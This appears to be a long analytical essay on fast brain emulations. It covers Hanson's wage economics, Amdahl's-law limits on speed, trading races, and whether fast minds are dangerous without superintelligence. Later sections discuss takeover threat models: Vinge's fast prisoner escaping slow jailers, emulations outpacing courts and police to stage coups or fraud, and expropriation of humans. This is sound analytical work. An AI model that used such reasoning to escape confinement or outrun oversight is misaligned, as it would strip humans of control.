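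*If Uploads Come First* uses the example of a contract lawyer to show how copying could drive down wages. Suppose that hardware costs $10 per subjective hour, human lawyers charge $200, and one emulated lawyer considers life worth living on $12 an hour. She agrees to be copied because the copy can earn well over $12. The copy borrows money for its hardware and repays the loan out of its fees. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the fee down a little. Copying remains profitable until the fee falls to $12, by which time most human lawyers have lost their work. Most emulations might refuse to live this way, but copies of the few who accept could fill all the jobs.

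In his interview with io9, Hanson said the wage for a job would equal the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training one emulation divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra pay it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the job. With thousands of copies, training costs almost nothing per worker. He expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware once 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

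The argument assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they don't organize to avoid competing with one another. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes both assumptions from the book in a review for Econlib. A copying cartel or a law against unlimited copying could keep wages up. Hanson doubts that either would last, because people could make copies secretly or move to a country that permitted them, and worldwide enforcement would require intense surveillance. His doubts are reasonable if hardware is cheap and easy to hide, but much weaker while one emulation fills a data center.

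Wages also can't fall below the rent on hardware, which may stay high if chip factories can't keep up with demand. And economists disagree about whether automating all work would lower wages. Total wages equal output multiplied by labor's share of it, so they could rise if output grew faster than the share shrank. Epoch AI argues that AI could push wages below subsistence because labor would multiply much faster than railroads and other physical capital, leaving each worker with less capital to work with. Whichever side is right, few employers will pay a human more than $12 an hour for a job an emulation can do equally well for $12, and a human can't live on that wage if it won't buy food and housing.

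Hanson argues that biological humans would live on capital, as retired people do now. Shareholders in the companies that build hardware and lend to emulations would receive part of what the emulations produce. He expects humans' total wealth to rise quickly even as their share of the world's wealth falls. Caplan disputes much of Hanson's book and has called its forecast of monthly doubling its craziest claim. But in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, he agrees that people could consume far more than their wages would buy, because they would own assets besides their labor.

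In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson's claim that most people would gain assumes that they hold roughly the same mix of assets as everyone else, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations. But many people own almost nothing except their ability to work, which would lose its value. Hanson advises them to diversify or save more, which is hard on a low income. Without savings, they would depend on public support or charity, and he told io9 that charity from emulations might consist mainly of an offer to become an emulation too.

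### Access and speed as separate inequalities

Cheaper scanning would narrow the gap between people who can upload and people who can't, but it wouldn't help an emulation that can't afford to run faster. Hanson expects wages to become more equal among emulations than they are among humans, but speeds to become much less equal.

The table shows how cheaper hardware would affect two people, one who spends $100,000 a year on running themselves and one who spends $100 million. It assumes that the price is proportional to speed and that no emulation can run faster than S = 10,000.

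| Price of a subjective year | Speed for $100,000 a year | Speed for $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $70 million | 0.0014 | 1.4 |
| $100,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| $1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| $10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At first, the falling price speeds up both emulations and leaves the ratio between their speeds at 1,000. The ratio shrinks only when the richer one reaches the maximum speed and the poorer one can catch up. Physical limits on speed therefore eventually make emulations more equal, and the lower the limit, the sooner this happens. The biological human stays at S = 1 throughout and falls further behind the emulations as they speed up.

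### Who owns the hardware?

Many technologies, such as mobile phones, were luxuries before they became ordinary. If computing keeps getting cheaper, uploading could spread in the same way, and there might never be a long period when only the rich can think fast. But while late buyers of phones get much the same benefits as early ones, an early fast emulation could spend the years before others are uploaded getting richer. *If Uploads Come First* predicts a large advantage for the first few people uploaded if scanning is expensive compared with copying, or if hardware is already cheap enough to run them very fast.

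This optimism assumes that anyone with money can buy or rent hardware on equal terms. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Concentrated ownership needn't mean restricted access, since several of these companies rent chips to customers and all five have many shareholders. But a company that found fast emulations extremely valuable would have a reason to stop renting out its chips and use them itself.

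Hanson's more hopeful forecast also depends on ownership: biological humans would have to own enough shares and land before wages fall, and emulations would have to respect those property rights afterward. He compares that respect to how working people today rarely rob the retired.

The emulations themselves might have owners. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan argues that owners would copy the most docile people and treat the copies as slaves. Hanson replies that slavery brings little profit when free workers earn barely more than their upkeep. His argument may hold for an average worker in a mature market, but it is less convincing early on, when wages are still far above the cost of hardware and an owner could keep the difference.

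If most people did lose out, Hanson would rather governments tax emulations and compensate the losers than ban uploading. But he notes that, counted per copy, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

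## What could a faster thinker do that others could not?

An emulation at S = 1,000 thinks a thousand times faster than a biological human, but it will rarely finish a job in a thousandth of the time. Most jobs involve some waiting, for a delivery, a reply, a court date or a cell culture, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait. The time saved depends mainly on how much of the job is thinking.

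### A formula for the gain

Suppose a task takes an ordinary person one year, and let p be the share of that year that goes on thinking. A mind with speedup S needs p/S years for the thinking and 1 − p years for everything else. It therefore finishes sooner by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/S).

Someone who thinks 1,000 times faster would finish a task about 9.9 times faster if thinking normally takes up 90% of the time, and about 91 times faster if it takes up 99%. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives the usual version, in which only part of a program's work can be divided among multiple processors.

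The gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), so very high speeds often add little. For a task that is 90% thinking, going from S = 1,000 to S = 1,000,000 raises the gain from 9.9 to 10. Waiting limits the gain much less at the speeds present chips might reach. At S = 5, the gain is 3.6 for a task that is 90% thinking and 4.8 for one that is 99% thinking.

The table applies the formula to five jobs. The durations and the shares of thinking are guesses, meant only to show how much the results differ.

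| Job | Share of thinking | Ordinary time | Time at S = 5 | Time at S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a hard theorem | 99.9% | 5 years | 1 year | 4 days |
| Writing a large program | 95% | 1 year | 2.9 months | 19 days |
| Negotiating a contract | 40% | 8 weeks | 5.4 weeks | 4.8 weeks |
| Fighting a lawsuit | 30% | 2 years | 18 months | 17 months |
| Running a drug trial | 10% | 6 years | 5.5 years | 5.4 years |

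A mathematician needs little besides the literature and somewhere to write, so thinking faster would speed up a proof by almost the same factor. A programmer would gain less, because they have to run the program to see whether it works and eventually show it to users. A drug trial would hardly speed up at all. As a commenter on *Superintelligence 5* points out, doctors have to follow patients for years to learn what a treatment does to them, and a superintelligent drug developer would have to wait too.

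### Better work in the same time

Applied to a fast thinker, Amdahl's law assumes that they do the same job as everybody else, only sooner. Sotala mentions an objection to the law by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who noticed that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. A fast thinker could do the same and put far more thought into each step that has to wait.

In a lawsuit this could be worth much more than the seven months saved. If the court allows 30 days for a reply, an emulation at S = 1,000 has 82 years to write it. If the other side hands over a million pages of documents, one lawyer reading a page every two minutes would need nearly 17 working years to finish. A firm would therefore divide the pages among dozens of people, none of whom would see the whole file. The emulation could read every page in about four days, even if it worked only eight hours out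 of each 24 it experienced, and could notice when a remark on page 12 contradicts an invoice on page 900,000. The negotiator in the earlier example has a similar advantage, with 22 months to think between one afternoon's meeting and the next morning's. The contract still takes nearly five weeks to agree, but by then the negotiator's side has thought through every clause.

Extra thought helps the drug developer too, though less. Most drugs that enter trials fail. If careful study of existing data raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. But the data may not contain the answer. Kevin Kelly argues this on his blog, The Technium, where he calls the belief that enough intelligence can solve such problems without further evidence "thinkism". He writes that experiments on living things take days, months or years, and that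 nobody can speed up the metabolism of the cell they are trying to study. A good enough simulation of a cell would overcome his objection, but biologists would need many slow experiments to build and check one.

People would also change which jobs they do. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 5* imagines everyone thinking ten times faster, so that the physical world seems ten times slower. Crops would seem to take ten times as long to grow, and factories would seem to tie up capital for ten times as long. Email would hardly seem slower. The commenter expects economic growth to jump while businesses reorganize around their faster workers, then slow again once they have made the easy changes. More of the work in such an economy would be thinking.

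### What a four-year lead is worth

Anna Salamon makes a much larger claim for speed in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. Salamon says the United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. Suppose the leader of a future arms race had the same lead, developed emulation first and already owned enough hardware to run its emulations at S = 1,000. The emulations would have four thousand years to think during those four years, and Salamon would like the leader to use that time to design careful safety measures.

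As a count of subjective time, this is correct. But four thousand years of experience needn't produce four thousand years of progress. If 90% of the work is thinking, four calendar years at S = 1,000 accomplish what would take ordinary researchers 40 years. If 99% is thinking, they accomplish 364 years' worth. To get even two thousand years' worth, thinking has to make up 99.9% of the work. (At S = 5 the four years can't become more than twenty.)

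Faster thinking would not have sped up the first atomic bomb much. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into plants for making enriched uranium and plutonium. Emulated physicists could have finished the theory in days, but they would still have had to wait for the material. They might have planned the plants better, but the project built several kinds of uranium plant partly because nobody knew which would work, and finding out took construction and testing.

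Computer chips are a more mixed case. Sotala describes a scenario called the speed explosion, in which emulated researchers design faster computers, move onto them and design the next generation even faster. Suppose a new chip takes two years to design and three months to manufacture. At S = 1,000, the design takes about 18 hours but manufacturing still takes three months, so new generations arrive about nine times as fast. Thinking even faster would barely help without a faster factory. Sotala also expects a bottleneck of this kind to stop the process. Even a ninefold gain would be enormous in the chip industry, but new generations sometimes need new factories, which take years to build.

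Other work has to wait for physical processes and events that no factory can speed up. Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* mention components that engineers must run for months to test their reliability, and astronomical events that happen once a decade.

Salamon's figure of four thousand years is therefore a fair guide to how much the leader could do in mathematics, theory, planning and some kinds of software. The safety measures Salamon has in mind would involve a lot of all four. The figure is a bad guide to how many new drugs, weapons or power stations the leader would have at the end. A group that wanted to make the most of its lead would choose problems it could solve without physical experiments or construction.

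### One fast mind or a thousand ordinary ones

A government that wanted more thinking done could hire more people instead of running a fast emulation. In an hour, a thousand people do a thousand hours of thinking in total, as does one emulation at S = 1,000. But they get the same result only if the work can be divided perfectly among the people.

An emulation that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can finish some problems much sooner than a thousand people working together, because some steps can't begin until earlier ones are done. Amdahl's law shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a problem takes one person 1,000 hours of thought, and 90% of the work divides evenly among a thousand people, while the other 10% must be done in sequence. The group needs about 101 hours, even if its members spend no time explaining things to one another. The emulation needs one hour. Long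 proofs, plans with many contingencies and designs for machines with tightly connected parts all involve many steps that depend on earlier ones.

In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace observes that companies, governments and academic fields react more slowly than the people in them. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can try to stop the thief at once, but the company can only rely on the procedures and staffing it planned months or years earlier. A fast emulation could do that kind of planning before the thief left the store.

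Grace concludes that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can do, at least as well, and could even make up for the group's diversity by trying different approaches in turn. This seems right for knowledge. At S = 1,000, a five-year doctorate takes less than two days, and one commenter expects that even at ten times human speed, project leaders would do much of their specialists' work themselves. The claim is less convincing for blind spots, because someone who has misunderstood a problem can check the solution a hundred times and still miss a mistake that a stranger might see in a minute. A thousand people are also more likely to include someone with exactly the talent the problem needs, and they can do more physical work at once, which matters in a laboratory.

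Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to put numbers on speed and headcount together. Their subject is research by AI systems, but the reasoning carries over to emulations. They imagine three companies with the same total amount of computing for experiments:

| Company | Working time | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800, none better than today's median researcher |
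| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000, of mixed ability |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000, all world-class |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match a year of SlowCorp's output in about five weeks at most, which would make it at least ten times as productive. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, so it should also bring at least a tenfold gain, and Greenblatt's best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks that slowing researchers down would cripple a company but speeding them up would hardly help has to explain why normal human speed is special.

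Greenblatt and Lifland assume that 50 times as many people are worth only about 3.2 times as much labor. If thinking 50 times as fast multiplied that by the full 50, the combined factor would be 160. The guess of 20 leaves a lot of room for delays that faster researchers can't remove, such as waiting for experiments. The guess also rests on the AI researchers thinking differently enough from one another to find the best ideas, which would be an optimistic assumption for a thousand copies of one person.

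One objection is that research may need labor and computing in proportion, as wheat needs both water and land. Losing 99% of the water would destroy most of a farmer's crop, even though having a hundred times as much would add very little. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because AI companies have increased their computing more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and the additional computing has remained useful. In a comment on the forum version, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), a reader replies that research is limited by the number of experiments near the largest size of the day, which hasn't grown in the same way. If the reader is right, twentyfold is too optimistic, since an experiment that uses the whole computer for a month takes a month however fast the researcher thinks.

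### Does more thinking still bring more discovery?

These calculations all assume that a thousand times as much thinking is worth a thousand times as much. Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* argue at length about whether that has ever been true of science.

Phil Goetz, one of the commenters, counted discoveries on four lists of important advances in science and technology, and reports that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of advances barely changed. Goetz blames the way science is organized. Scientists can read only so many papers, and they mostly read the ones that others already cite, so most of what a larger profession produces goes unnoticed.

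Others think that earlier scientists took the easy discoveries. A physicist in the discussion gives the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first paper reported fairly simple measurements and led to a Nobel Prize. Within a few years, a publishable experiment might require placing another material between two graphene sheets, keeping the layers perfectly smooth, wiring them in exact positions, and then destroying the base they were built on. The physicist had done one of the simple experiments and could never do one that simple in the field again. The physicist asks whether Goetz really believes that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and keep making progress at today's rate.

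That question is hard for Goetz to answer. A list of the most important advances also has limited space, so its total will tend to stay steady whatever scientists do. But another commenter observes that the counts would fit almost any explanation, including bureaucracy and a failure to recognize living geniuses.

How much a fast mind could achieve depends heavily on which explanation is right. If the trouble is that scientists can't keep up with one another's work, an emulation at S = 1,000 mostly escapes it, because it can read the whole literature of its field and doesn't need a thousand colleagues. A thousand years of its thinking might then be worth far more than a year's work by a thousand scientists. If the trouble is that most of the easy discoveries have been made, the emulation would use up the rest in its first few weeks and then face problems that grow harder as fast as it solves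 them. Goetz suggests a partial way out, in which people who find a problem too hard build better tools until they can solve it. This works well for a fast mind if the tool is a theorem, but much less well if it must be physically built, like a particle accelerator.

The graphene story seems to me the better account of experimental science. It suggests that four thousand subjective years would produce less than four thousand years' worth of discoveries, even in subjects that need no laboratory.

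### Races that speed alone decides

In some contests, a tiny lead decides who wins. Sotala calculates that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of thinking time each year, and argues that it would outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. In financial markets, people earn money from speed alone, and the effect has been measured.

When the price of a stock-index future jumps in Chicago, sellers in London may briefly still be offering related shares at the old price. The first trader to accept such an offer makes a nearly certain profit, unless the seller cancels it in time. Traders call this latency arbitrage. Ordinary market records show who won these races but omit traders who tried too late, so researchers couldn't tell how common such races were.

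Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, solved this by getting every message that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other about the 350 largest British companies. The data cover 43 trading days in 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to failed orders and cancellations. The researchers counted a race whenever at least two participants went after the same offer at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. To measure what winning was worth, they compared the price in the race with the market price shortly afterward.

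Aquilina and colleagues found 537 races a day between trading firms for each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average prize was only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. But races made up about 22% of all trading in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them. They estimate that the total prize is about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for the worldwide figure.

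The winners of these races didn't need to know or understand more than the losers, which supports the idea that speed can be profitable without greater intelligence, and that the profits can go to very few. But the races are weak evidence about fast thought, because the programs in them react by fixed rules. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal. An emulation at S = 1,000 would take 200 millionths of a second, still 20 to 40 times longer than the usual winning margin, so it would lose to existing programs. It would do better with questions that take a person an hour, such as whether a company is hiding something in its new accounts. It could answer in 3.6 seconds, but its profit would depend on judging the accounts better than the AI programs that also read them in seconds.

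The profits also depend on the exchange's rules. An exchange handles orders one at a time, so someone has to come first even when everyone has the same news and equipment. If it instead collected orders for a short interval and processed them together, a lead of a few microseconds would usually be worth nothing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. An emulation's advantage in a lawsuit or a negotiation would be harder to remove by changing the rules, because a 30-day deadline for both sides would still give the emulation 82 years of thinking time.

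### The drawbacks of living fast

One drawback of being a fast emulation would be loneliness. At S = 1,000, an emulation would wait 2.7 years for a friend to answer a letter the next day. A parent running at that speed would live a thousand years between a child's fifth and sixth birthdays. The emulation could slow down for conversations and family life, but it would give up its speed advantage while it did so. Otherwise, it would have to rely on other fast emulations for company.

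Computers would also seem slow to a thinker at S = 1,000. A 3-gigahertz processor would appear to run at 3 megahertz, a lower clock rate than IBM's first personal computer had in 1981, although a modern chip does far more in each cycle. A web page that loads in one second would seem to take 17 minutes, and a simulation that runs overnight would seem to take most of a year. Buying more processors would help only with programs that can be split into parts that run at the same time. Salamon suggests that people experimenting with AI programs would benefit, because they would find it easier to keep track of them. For most other work, the slowness would be a handicap. A programmer whose tests run for an hour would wait what feels like six weeks for the results, and might check the code by hand instead.

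Nobody knows what centuries of experience would do to a human mind. Someone scanned at 40 and run at S = 1,000 would reach a subjective age of 120 after 29 days. The emulated brain needn't decay physically with age, but it would keep learning and forming habits for far longer than any brain has. The person's memory might fill up, or their opinions might harden. Hanson expects emulations to become less flexible with experience and eventually to retire in favor of younger copies.

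Sotala mentions two remedies that Shulman proposed for tiredness and boredom. The operators could edit the brain to remove their effects, or keep replacing the tired emulation with a rested copy, as in Hanson's scheme for saving on hardware. Starting again from a fresh copy might also fix rigidity, but it would also lose the memories formed since that copy was made. Salamon's four thousand years might then consist of a hundred 40-year careers, connected only by written notes. If every new copy spent its first five years reading the notes, that would take up an eighth of the time, and the share would rise as the notes piled up.

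## Does the danger require superintelligence?

The best-known warnings about machines taking power from people concern machines cleverer than any human. A fast emulation of an ordinary person would be no cleverer than that person, so those warnings may not apply to it. Does the danger require AI that surpasses humans, meaning artificial general intelligence (AGI) that engineers build without copying a brain? Does it require minds that think better than people, not only faster? Does it require a mind that meets at least one definition of superintelligence? The answers to these three questions can differ because, under some definitions, a person who thinks fast enough is a superintelligence.

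### When a fast mind counts as superintelligent

In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguishes speed from other kinds of superiority while arguing that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to jailers who think a million times more slowly. He argues that the prisoner would find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time. Vinge calls such a fast mind weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would be more than a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed, though he admits that it is hard to say what it would be like. To show the difference, he imagines a dog's mind running very fast and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

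Presumably it wouldn't. Bostrom makes a similar point with elephants and whales, whose brains probably have more raw computing power than ours but can't do what ours do. He attributes the difference to particular features of the human brain.

Vinge's point holds in practice, even though people, unlike dogs, can follow any procedure they can write down. With unlimited paper and patience, a person could in principle work through the calculations of a much cleverer mind, but this would be too slow even for a fast emulation. If an emulation at S = 1,000,000 did one step of arithmetic per subjective second, it would need about 32 years of clock time to work out one second of another person's thought, using Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain. A cleverer mind would presumably take longer. An emulation that wanted a cleverer mind's answers would have to build that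 mind and run it on a computer.

Bostrom is more willing to call speed a form of superintelligence, if the mind is several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster than a human one. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes his other two forms. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organization across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom has in mind a lead over people as large as people's lead over chimpanzees or dolphins.

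In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers assumes that making a mind faster, with no other relevant change, doesn't make it more intelligent. He reserves "superintelligence" for something at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He would count an emulation of an average person as AI, since it is artificial and at human level, but it would stay at that level however fast it ran.

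Chalmers also separates two kinds of runaway progress that people often describe together. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The other is the speed explosion that Sotala discusses, which makes only the hardware faster. If speed doubles with every two subjective years of work, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The total approaches four years:

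2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, though they would reinforce each other. Chalmers imagines that each doubling of speed also brings a 10% gain in intelligence. After ten generations, the machines would be about 1,000 times faster but only 2.6 times more intelligent (if intelligence can be measured that way). Physical limits would eventually stop both explosions.

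| Speedup (S) | Vinge | Bostrom | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hardly superhuman | Not a superintelligence | Human-level AI |
| 10,000 | Weakly superhuman | Speed superintelligence | Human-level AI |
| 1,000,000 | Weakly superhuman | Speed superintelligence | Human-level AI |

Vinge names no minimum speed, so we have to judge what his argument implies for S = 5. His prisoner has 2,700 years to think for each of the jailers' days, while a prisoner at S = 5 would have five days. Ordinary prisoners already have something like that advantage, because they can think about escape all day while their guards have other things to do, yet most of them stay in prison. A factor of five is also less than one order of magnitude, which is too little to count as superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. Running more such emulations wouldn't soon create a collective superintelligence either. If all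 the AI chips in the world ran them, they could currently do about as much thinking as 10,000 people, and Bostrom says that even a 50% increase in the world's population would fall far short of collective superintelligence.

### Ordinary motives and a large speedup

The case for danger without better minds goes roughly like this:

1. An emulation has the same kinds of motives as the person it copies.
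2. Some people seriously harm others when they expect to gain from it and get away with it.
3. Other people prevent much of this harm by noticing what is going on and responding in time.
4. A large enough speedup lets someone plan and act before slower people can respond.
5. Sooner or later, someone willing to cause such harm will be a fast emulation or control one.

If all five are true, fast emulations could cause serious harm without having a single idea that was beyond human ability.

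Emulations would have human motives almost by definition, since a copy without them would be a poor copy. Many people find this reassuring. Salamon calls emulations a relatively known quantity compared with other AI, because they would share our values, but adds that this has a downside, which she illustrates with a picture of marching soldiers. Vinge worries that amplifying the intelligence of individual humans would create "a rather sinister elite". He writes that people evolved to treat competition as deadly, and that a creature engineers built from scratch might be more benign. He was writing about people who work closely with computers, but his reasoning applies at least as well to emulations. It is less certain that an emulation would keep its original's character after centuries of subjective time, and any change might make it kinder or crueler.

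History leaves little doubt that people of ordinary intelligence can do enormous harm. Dictators and slave traders didn't need to be cleverer than their victims or the people who worked for them. In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), Caplan gives the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of death and quickly built him a bomb. Hanson doubts that fear usually makes creative people more productive, but in this case Stalin got his bomb without being a physicist himself.

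Speed matters mainly because it weakens other people's ability to respond. Voters, courts, police forces and rival companies all need time to notice a problem and agree on what to do. If they take a week, an emulation at S = 1,000 has 19 years to prepare for their response, while one at S = 5 has five weeks. Vinge thinks competition is less deadly today partly because losers can adopt the winners' methods and join their enterprises. A biological human can copy a rival's business plan, but can't match a rival who thinks 1,000 times faster without becoming an emulation too.

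The claim that speed can defeat these restraints is the hardest to establish, and Vinge's prisoner shows why. Thinking for a thousand years won't reveal what is on the other side of a wall. If a jailer takes ten seconds to answer a question, the prisoner has 116 days to prepare the next sentence, but an hour of conversation still brings at most 360 replies. The prisoner can escape only if there is a weakness that can be found by careful thought and exploited over the data link, such as a gullible jailer or a flaw in the lock's software. Most fast emulations would have far more ways to act, since they would presumably have bank accounts, employees and internet access.

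The danger also depends on someone with bad intentions getting a fast emulation, which may never happen. But even one emulation would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year on present hardware, so the first owners would be governments, large companies and very rich people, some of them already competing for power. The emulation itself needn't be ruthless if it obeys someone who is. The argument also requires a speed gap between the fast person and everyone who might stop them. If honest emulations run at the same speed and are watching, the would-be criminal has no more time than they do.

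The argument that fast thinkers could do serious harm without superintelligence is much more convincing for large-scale fraud, blackmail or a coup in one country than for taking permanent control of the world, which would be harder.

### Would the fast mind run out of ideas?

One reply is that a person who only thinks faster will soon exhaust what ordinary human thought can achieve. One reason is Kelly's point that experiments are slow. Another, drawn from Vinge's example of the dog, is that some problems may need concepts that no human brain can form, even with extra centuries to think. Bostrom suggests that these would be problems with many interlocking parts, where no step of the solution can be checked without the others, and that they might include some kinds of strategy.

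This is a good reason to doubt that a fast human could do everything a quality superintelligence could, but it is much less reassuring about crime and politics. People have seized countries and emptied banks using ideas that any competent adult can understand. They usually lacked enough time to find the right opportunity, prepare for every likely response and avoid careless mistakes, but a fast emulation would have it.

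Mental aging could be a more practical limit. Vinge expects a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. It might burn out even sooner, because three weeks at a million times human speed is about 57,000 years. Vinge writes in the same essay that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

Suppose that an emulation stays mentally flexible for 50 subjective years. Running continuously at S = 1,000, it would use them up in 18 days, and few plots to seize power could succeed so quickly. But its operators could run it at that speed for one hour a day and pause it for the rest. It would then have 42 subjective days to think about each day's events, and its 50 years would last for more than 14 months. Aging would therefore make a long plot harder, and might force the emulation to hand the plot over to a fresh copy, but it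 wouldn't remove the advantage of speed.

### Numbers, laws and hardware

Biological humans would also begin with nearly all the other advantages. There are about 8 billion of them, so even an emulation at S = 10,000 would do only about 1/800,000 as much thinking as they do. They would own the data centers, supply the electricity and run the police. In the early years, a few people with access to the building could probably switch off a troublesome emulation.

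Hanson hopes that humans could live on their shares and land, which would require more durable protection. In *The Age of Em*, he suggests that emulations might be reluctant to rob or kill humans because both groups would use the same legal, financial and political systems, and because many emulations would still have social ties to humans. Emulations that voided humans' property rights might endanger their own. Caplan adds that humans who kept their shares would be no more under the emulations' control than General Motors' majority shareholders are under the control of its assembly workers.

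But Caplan doesn't think this protection would last, and his reason depends only on speed. He points out that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, he calculates, the chance per human year would be around 40%. That corresponds to about 100 generations a year. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years, the number of generations per calendar year is S/25, and the yearly risk is

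1 − 0.995^(S/25).

| Speedup (S) | Generations per calendar year | Chance of expropriation per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 87% |

The emulations in this calculation are no cleverer or greedier than people. They become more dangerous only because they think faster, so more happens among them in each calendar year.

The calculation assumes that every generation makes a fresh decision with the same odds as the last, which is probably too pessimistic. If 50 generations have respected human property, the 51st has probably inherited strong habits and institutions for doing so. Some of the risk also depends on events that running emulations faster wouldn't make more frequent, such as wars between human governments or the construction of new data centers. But the habits might also weaken, because after a few thousand subjective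 years, no emulation in a young generation would personally remember anyone who had lived in a biological body.

Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that even if humans survive the age of emulations, he can tell them little about what comes afterward. Caplan asked him to explain what was wrong with the argument if he rejected it. The 0.5% is still a guess, but the exchange shows that laws that work well at human speed may need to be far more reliable when they restrain people who think much faster.

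### Would emulations build AGI first?

Another objection is that emulations, even if they could be dangerous, would be in charge only briefly. Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman, says that whole brain emulation "is not a stable state". If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. A society with fast emulations would therefore either end up with AGI or find a lasting way to stop research. Salamon adds that the period might also end early if a group of related emulations took over, or if competition gradually eliminated human values. The stable outcomes in the talk are totalitarianism, human extinction, and a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion.

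Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He asks which ways of making human-level AI are "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve the method to produce something more intelligent. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation isn't extendible beyond a certain point either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is still a copy of the same brain. Reaching greater-than-human intelligence therefore requires another method. Emulations could speed up its development by doing research on fast hardware or in large groups, and by revealing how brains work. Engineers might also improve emulations by editing them.

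Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the other two, and could do so sooner than present-day humans could create any of the three. But present-day humans could also develop that technology given long enough, so his claim doesn't settle how quickly a superintelligence would do it.

The formula for a fast thinker's gain gives a rough estimate of how long emulations would take to build AGI. Suppose that AGI is still 30 years of ordinary research away when emulations appear, and that they replace the human researchers one for one. If 90% of the work is thinking, emulations at S = 5 would finish in about eight years and emulations at S = 1,000 in about three. If 99% is thinking, emulations at S = 1,000 would finish in about four months. The 30 years is only an illustration. The remaining research could take less time, or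 AI researchers could build AGI before anyone emulates a brain.

Emulations could do harm even if this period were short. Four months at S = 1,000 is more than 300 subjective years, which is plenty of time to plan a coup. The period could also make AGI more dangerous, if rival groups of fast researchers hurried to build it before slower people could discuss whether they should. Salamon, however, thinks emulation probably improves the odds of a good outcome, because the leading group could spend its extra time on safety. Both possibilities depend on the emulations' speed, even though the greatest danger in them comes from AGI.

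### Why Hanson expects no sudden superintelligence

Hanson expects a whole civilization of emulations to exist before anything much cleverer replaces it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his main argument, which is against a scenario in which one small team improves its AI so quickly that, within days to months, it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world economy. Hanson compares this scenario to a comic-book supervillain plot.

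He gives 15 reasons, several of which concern how progress happens. He says that in 60 years of AI research, large changes in design have made only a modest difference to performance, and better algorithms have tended to follow better hardware. He also argues that brains resemble cities or ecosystems, in which having many capable parts matters more than the overall plan. Most research progress, in his view, doesn't come from a few geniuses, and intelligence isn't vastly more useful for research than for other work. If he is right, no single insight would let one team get far ahead, and improvements would spread through an economy in which emulations still did most of the work.

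Muehlhauser considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the scenario, but agrees with a reader who complains that Hanson's short, confident statements go well beyond the evidence he cites. A larger problem is that arguments against a sudden leap by one team don't rule out a rapid but widely shared transition to AGI. Thousands of companies could build AGI together, through many small improvements, and still end the age of emulations.

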